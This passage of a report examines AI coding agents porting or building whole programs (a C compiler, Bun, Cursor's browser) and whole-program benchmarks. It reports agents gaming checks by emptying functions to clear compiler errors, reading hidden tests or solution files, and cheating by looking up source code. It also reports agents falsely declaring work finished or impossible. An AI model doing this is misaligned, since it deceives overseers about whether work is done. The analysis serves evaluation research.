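These are rough estimates, particularly at 80%, where the curve extends far below the shortest tasks in the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed between the two months. But the estimates show how both sides can find support in the same results. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, similar to the pace on METR's chart but from a much lower level, while the 80% horizon barely moved. OpenAI's agents became much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but not much more reliable on short ones.

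## Building or porting a whole program

In 2026, agents carried out some projects that would have taken people months or years, far beyond the limit of about 16 hours where METR's chart becomes unreliable. They did this even though agents still failed at most of OpenAI's own research tasks of four to eight hours. The agents made many mistakes on the large projects too, but where the work went well, software could check it in thousands of small pieces, so a mistake usually led to another attempt instead of a failed project.

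### A compiler from scratch

Carlini asked for a C compiler written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler catches many common memory errors. The C compiler had to be compatible with GCC, build Linux, support several types of processor and use no outside libraries. He specified a few parts of the internal design and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access.

No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task, such as handling "if" statements, by creating a text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Other agents had standing jobs: one merged duplicate code, because language models often reimplement existing functions, and another criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust programmer.

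Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Test runs printed only a few lines, because long output would crowd out other information in the model's context. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% sample. Each agent always received the same sample, so it could see exactly what it had broken. The samples varied between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

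The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. It built several databases, the game Doom, and a version of Linux that starts on three types of processor. The project cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of code. Carlini had given the same job to earlier models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real project.

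The compiler still had clear limits:

- On x86 processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this part.
- The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, had bugs. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- The compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
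- Some programs would not compile at all.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes frequently broke something that already worked. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and likened it to a competent textbook implementation. C compilers are also unusually well documented, so the agents had little to invent.

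### Half a million lines of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for installing, testing and packaging it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun's code sometimes released memory too early, twice or never, which caused crashes and leaks. Rust prevents many of these mistakes, so in May 2026 Sumner had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, which took eleven days.

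In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the rewrite. The agents' work cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

He decided to keep Bun's architecture and translate it file by file, leaving improvements for later. About 50 workflows divided up the labour. In a typical workflow, one agent did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The port went through these stages:

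1. **Rules.** Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then went through every field of every data structure and recorded how long its memory had to last.
2. **Trial.** Agents translated three files.
3. **Translation.** Up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files, writing about 1,300 lines per minute at the peak. None of the code worked yet.
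4. **Compiler errors.** The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors. A workflow sorted them by file and by crate, a part of the program that compiles separately, and shared them out.
5. **First runs.** Agents fixed crashes until each of Bun's commands would start.
6. **Tests.** Agents worked through failing test files, first on one machine and then on six combinations of operating system and processor.

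The test suite was the main reason this was possible. Sumner's team had written it in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could use the same tests on the new version. On one Linux system, the suite makes nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

The reviewing agents saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the agent that made them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but it set a library to close a connection later and freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it a second time.

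#### What the engineer did

Over the eleven days, Sumner watched the agents' workflows, looked for problems in their output and changed their instructions. Early on, several agents ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. When he asked for every crate to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

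He also read a lot of the Rust code next to the original. Before merging it into the main version of Bun, he checked that the tests were running and not skipped, and he tried commands himself. The port therefore shows what agents can do when an expert who wrote the original program supervises them closely.

#### What broke afterwards

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

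In one case, the original code ran a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that something is true. Zig always runs that step, but the Rust version removes the whole assertion, including the step, from the builds users receive. Automatic reloading of web pages therefore broke for some users, though it worked in the developers' test builds.

In another, an agent had written 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

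Nineteen regressions is one per 28,000 lines of the original, a very low rate. But others may not have been found yet, and in early July the Rust version was publicly available only as a preview. Sumner says Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had used it since 17 June. Willison (2026) supports this, having found the unreleased version number in his own copy of the tool. The port also fixed 128 old bugs. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use dropped from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6.

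### Did Cursor's browser work?

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, announced that its agents had worked for nearly a week on a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company organised them. In the first design, as in Carlini's, equal agents claimed tasks, but they coordinated through a single shared file. Agents failed to release their claims, and twenty of them achieved no more than two or three would have. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

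Cursor then separated planning from coding. A main planner divided the project and could hand an area to another planner, which could divide it again. Workers carried out the tasks on their own copies of the code and reported to the planner that had requested the work. Up to about 2,000 agents ran at once. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers concluded that such a group could "mostly" keep working for days without losing its way.

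Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code did not compile. An attempt to build it produced 34 errors. The blogger found that none of the last 100 commits, or saved changes, compiled cleanly. Cursor had published a video but no build instructions and no version known to work.

Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). It displayed Google's home page and his own website legibly, but with obvious flaws such as a huge plus sign next to a search button. When Lin demonstrated the browser a few days later, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but a little slow. An agent had disabled the unfinished engine for JavaScript, which most modern websites rely on (Willison,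 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains why so many commits failed. When the system required every commit to be free of errors, a single typing mistake could stop all work, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in one another's way. Cursor therefore allowed small errors, expecting other agents to fix them soon. Lin acknowledges that such a system needs a separate, regularly repaired version for release.

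The critic was right that Cursor had announced a browser nobody outside the company could run. The critic also suggested that it had never compiled, but the 100 commits are weaker evidence for that, because at the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour they cover only six minutes. The agents had built a program that displays many pages, though it was far from a complete browser.

The program also used some existing code. The agents had included a library for arranging elements on a page, and one added an outside JavaScript engine because the project's own was not ready. Lin attributed this to his instructions, which did not say what the agents had to write themselves.

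The amount of code is also a poor guide to what the project achieved. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that, after the dispute, embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days and produced a 20,000-line browser that used no outside Rust libraries. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines. Nobody compared the two browsers' features systematically, but a browser can evidently display real pages with far less code than Cursor's agents wrote.

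### What each project started with

The three projects gave their agents very different amounts to work from.

| | C compiler | Bun in Rust | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Carlini's goals, including compatibility with GCC | The behaviour of the existing program | Published web standards |
| Reference | GCC | The Zig code, file by file | Images of correctly displayed pages |
| Main checks | Compiler test suites and real programs to build | Rust compiler and over a million checks | Rust compiler and screenshots |
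| Architecture | A few requirements | Copied from the original | Left to the agents |
| Result | Builds Linux, with some help from GCC | Passed the full test suite; 19 known regressions | Shows many pages legibly, without JavaScript |

The project with the most material to copy produced the most reliable program, and the browser, which had the least, was the least finished. The projects used different models, budgets and amounts of supervision, so the starting material cannot explain the whole difference. Money alone didn't make up for the browser's lack of a reference program. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that the browser would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

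### How a verifier brings the result closer

A verifier is anything that automatically checks whether a task, or part of it, is done. Agents translating Bun find out whether the whole program works only once, at the very end. The Rust compiler instead gave them 16,000 errors to fix along the way, or 250 for each of 64 agents. Each error message gives a file and a line, so an agent can fix the error without understanding the whole program, then compile again to check the fix.

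With these checks, the agents could succeed even if they were quite unreliable. Suppose that each attempted fix works 90% of the time. The chance of fixing all 16,000 errors on the first attempt is practically zero. But if the agents retry only the failures, on average 1,600 errors remain after one round, 160 after two and fewer than one after five.

This assumes that the fixes cause no new errors. If every attempted fix introduces b new ones on average, each round multiplies the number of errors by 0.1 + b.

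| New errors per attempted fix | Errors left after 5 rounds | Rounds until fewer than one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 164 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 2,689 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 16,000 | Never |

The last row resembles what Carlini saw near the end of the compiler project, when fixes kept breaking other features. Adding agents does not help at that point. Carlini made it harder for agents to save changes that broke existing code, and new errors then appeared more slowly. In Cursor's system, the level of errors stayed roughly steady while the agents kept adding features. Lin considered this acceptable because the level did not rise.

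The verifier also has to measure the right thing. The agents that emptied Bun's functions reduced the number of compiler errors as instructed, much as the boat in CoastRunners collected points without finishing the race. Bun's tests would have caught the empty functions later, which limited the damage. Carlini thought a verifier for unsupervised agents has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

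### Why the joins between parts still fail

Dividing a program into files or crates makes each piece easier to check, but some faults appear only when the pieces are combined. Carlini's comparison with GCC let agents look for bugs in separate groups of Linux files. Even then, some pairs of files failed when the agents' compiler compiled both, although each file worked when GCC compiled the other. A program with 1,448 files, like Bun, has more than a million possible pairs. In most pairs the two files are unrelated, but nobody has a complete list of the pairs that are related.

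Bun had this problem before the agents could start on the compiler errors. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, so two parts could depend on each other. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates, and Rust does not allow circular dependencies between crates. Agents had to work out where the interdependent code belonged and move it, which required looking at many files at once.

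Agents that work at the same time can also interfere with each other. In Cursor's project, one agent could break code that others were writing by changing how a function was called. A similar failure occurred between phases of the Bun port. An agent left a note that a later phase should replace the temporary value of 64 with the right one, but no later phase did.

Tests of the whole program can catch such faults, but they point less clearly to the cause. A failed test may show that a page does not reload, but not which of several files is responsible. Each file may look correct to an agent that sees only that file. The assertion that broke automatic reloading is an extreme case, because the fault appeared only in the version for users and not in the developers' own builds.

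### Whole-program benchmarks

Successful projects attract attention, so they are a biased sample of what agents can do. Benchmarks also count the failures.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a working program and its documentation, without source code or internet access. The models had to write a program that behaved the same way, using any language and design. The 200 originals range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines. Hidden tests, typically about 770 per program, compare the new program's output with the original's.

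No model passed every test for any program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for six of the 200 programs (3%).

Part of the reason is strict scoring, which counts a program as a failure if it fails any test. If 770 tests were independent, a program would need about a 99.9% chance of passing each one to have an even chance of passing them all. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because failures often have a common cause. Carlini's compiler, which passed 99% of most test suites, would also count as a failure under this rule.

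The models also did far less work than the agents in the large projects. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program, about a five-thousandth of the cost of the C compiler. GPT 5.4 stopped after an average of 16 calls, although the limit was 1,000 steps. These models did not finish whole programs in a simple harness, but the benchmark did not test them with a larger budget and a more persistent harness.

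*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer jobs and gave the agents more feedback. Its 20 tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They include writing a C compiler in Rust and porting Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, from Go to Rust. Others involve building copies of commercial products such as Slack, or training and speeding up AI models.

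Most tasks come with visible tests that the agent can use as it works, but stricter hidden tests determine the result. For some of the product copies, another agent also operates the interface as a user would, and the final score is the lower of the two results, so a good backend can't make up for an unusable interface.

The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 runs in all. Every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs. Agents often checked their own work poorly, declared a task impossible or stopped too early. Lin had seen a similar problem when a single copy of Opus 4.5 repeatedly announced that the browser was finished long before it was.

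In 13.8% of the runs, agents also tried to get around the task or its checks, for example by examining the hidden tests or reading a solution file. More time gives an agent more opportunities to look for shortcuts. Yang and colleagues tested four models on ProgramBench with internet access but forbade cheating. A panel of language models judged that the three stronger models had cheated on 20% to 36% of programs, usually by looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain.

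Both benchmarks appeared in the first half of 2026, and neither tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. SWE-Marathon gave an agent at most ten hours, while the C compiler took sixteen agents two weeks. SWE-Marathon's results are therefore better evidence about unsupervised work within a working day than about large, well-funded projects.

### What passing tests leave out

Tests examine only some of a program's behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that their generated tests for the programming language PHP would run 62% of the original code, slightly less than the tests written by PHP's own developers. The tests would miss a fault in the rest of the code. Desai and colleagues cite another benchmark, SpecBench, in which the gap between visible and hidden test results widened as programs grew. An agent that sees only the visible tests can therefore appear to be doing better on a large program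 than it is.

Most tests also do not measure how easily someone else could change the code. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put a whole program into a single file and to write longer functions than people do. This does not necessarily affect the program's output, but it makes the program harder to divide among several developers or agents. Carlini considered the compiler's code reasonable but well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer.

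Software Improvement Group analysed the browser's structure and gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the lowest 5% of the systems it sees. It estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. The company sells the tool that produced the score, and it did not time anyone making changes. Still, the browser's architecture score was 2.1 out of 5, which reflects closely tangled components. This fits Lin's account that the first simple version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser.

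Lin also describes a later run in which agents reorganised the browser into many separate crates. Most of the code was broken for a time, but after a few days the agents had it working again. This suggests that agents can sometimes repair a poor architecture, though Lin did not publish a measure of the code's quality before and after.

People who maintain software have to consider all this before they accept a change. METR had found on smaller tasks that agents did much worse when it judged the whole result than when it relied on automatic scores. Although every test had passed, Sumner merged Bun's port only after reading code and trying the program himself. His team already understood the new code's structure because it closely resembled the old code, which made the port easier to accept than a new program with the same test results would have been.

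The extra work after the code is written may be one reason AI has increased coding activity more than finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2). People may be using the time they save to review and test, releases may contain more, or agents may produce code that nobody needs. The two percentages alone do not show which is right.

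### Which parts are still hard?

Whole-program work has become much easier for agents when they copy an existing program and have good tests. Bun is the clearest example, since people were soon using the result every day. But an expert supervised that work. On comparable jobs done alone, the best systems in SWE-Marathon still failed more than 70% of the time in June 2026. A team porting an old program that lacks a thorough test suite would first have to write one, or accept that it can't tell whether the port is correct.

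Agents' ability to design a new program is harder to assess, because none of the three projects involved a new kind of software. Compilers and browsers have published standards and decades of earlier examples. The results were weaker where the agents chose the design, as with the browser's first architecture and the single-file programs in ProgramBench. When Yang and colleagues required models to use a different language from the original program's, the three GPT models did slightly better. These models had apparently not been choosing the language that suited them best, even for programs whose behaviour was fully determined.

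Design decisions also lack the quick feedback that compiler errors provide. It may not be clear whether a program's architecture is good until someone tries to add a feature a year later, and by then many other decisions have affected the outcome. This is the sparse-reward and credit-assignment problem again, over a much longer period than any of the training runs or benchmarks.

There is even less evidence about maintenance over many years. Bun's team now runs software that constantly feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. When this finds a fault, an agent proposes a repair and people review it. This had produced about 15 proposed repairs by July, so agents can help with upkeep when a fault is easy to reproduce. But maintainers also have to decide which requests to refuse, which old behaviour users depend on and when to replace a part that still works. Lin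 started the browser project in November 2025, Carlini's compiler dates from early 2026 and Bun's port from May, so nobody has maintained any of these codebases for much longer than a year.
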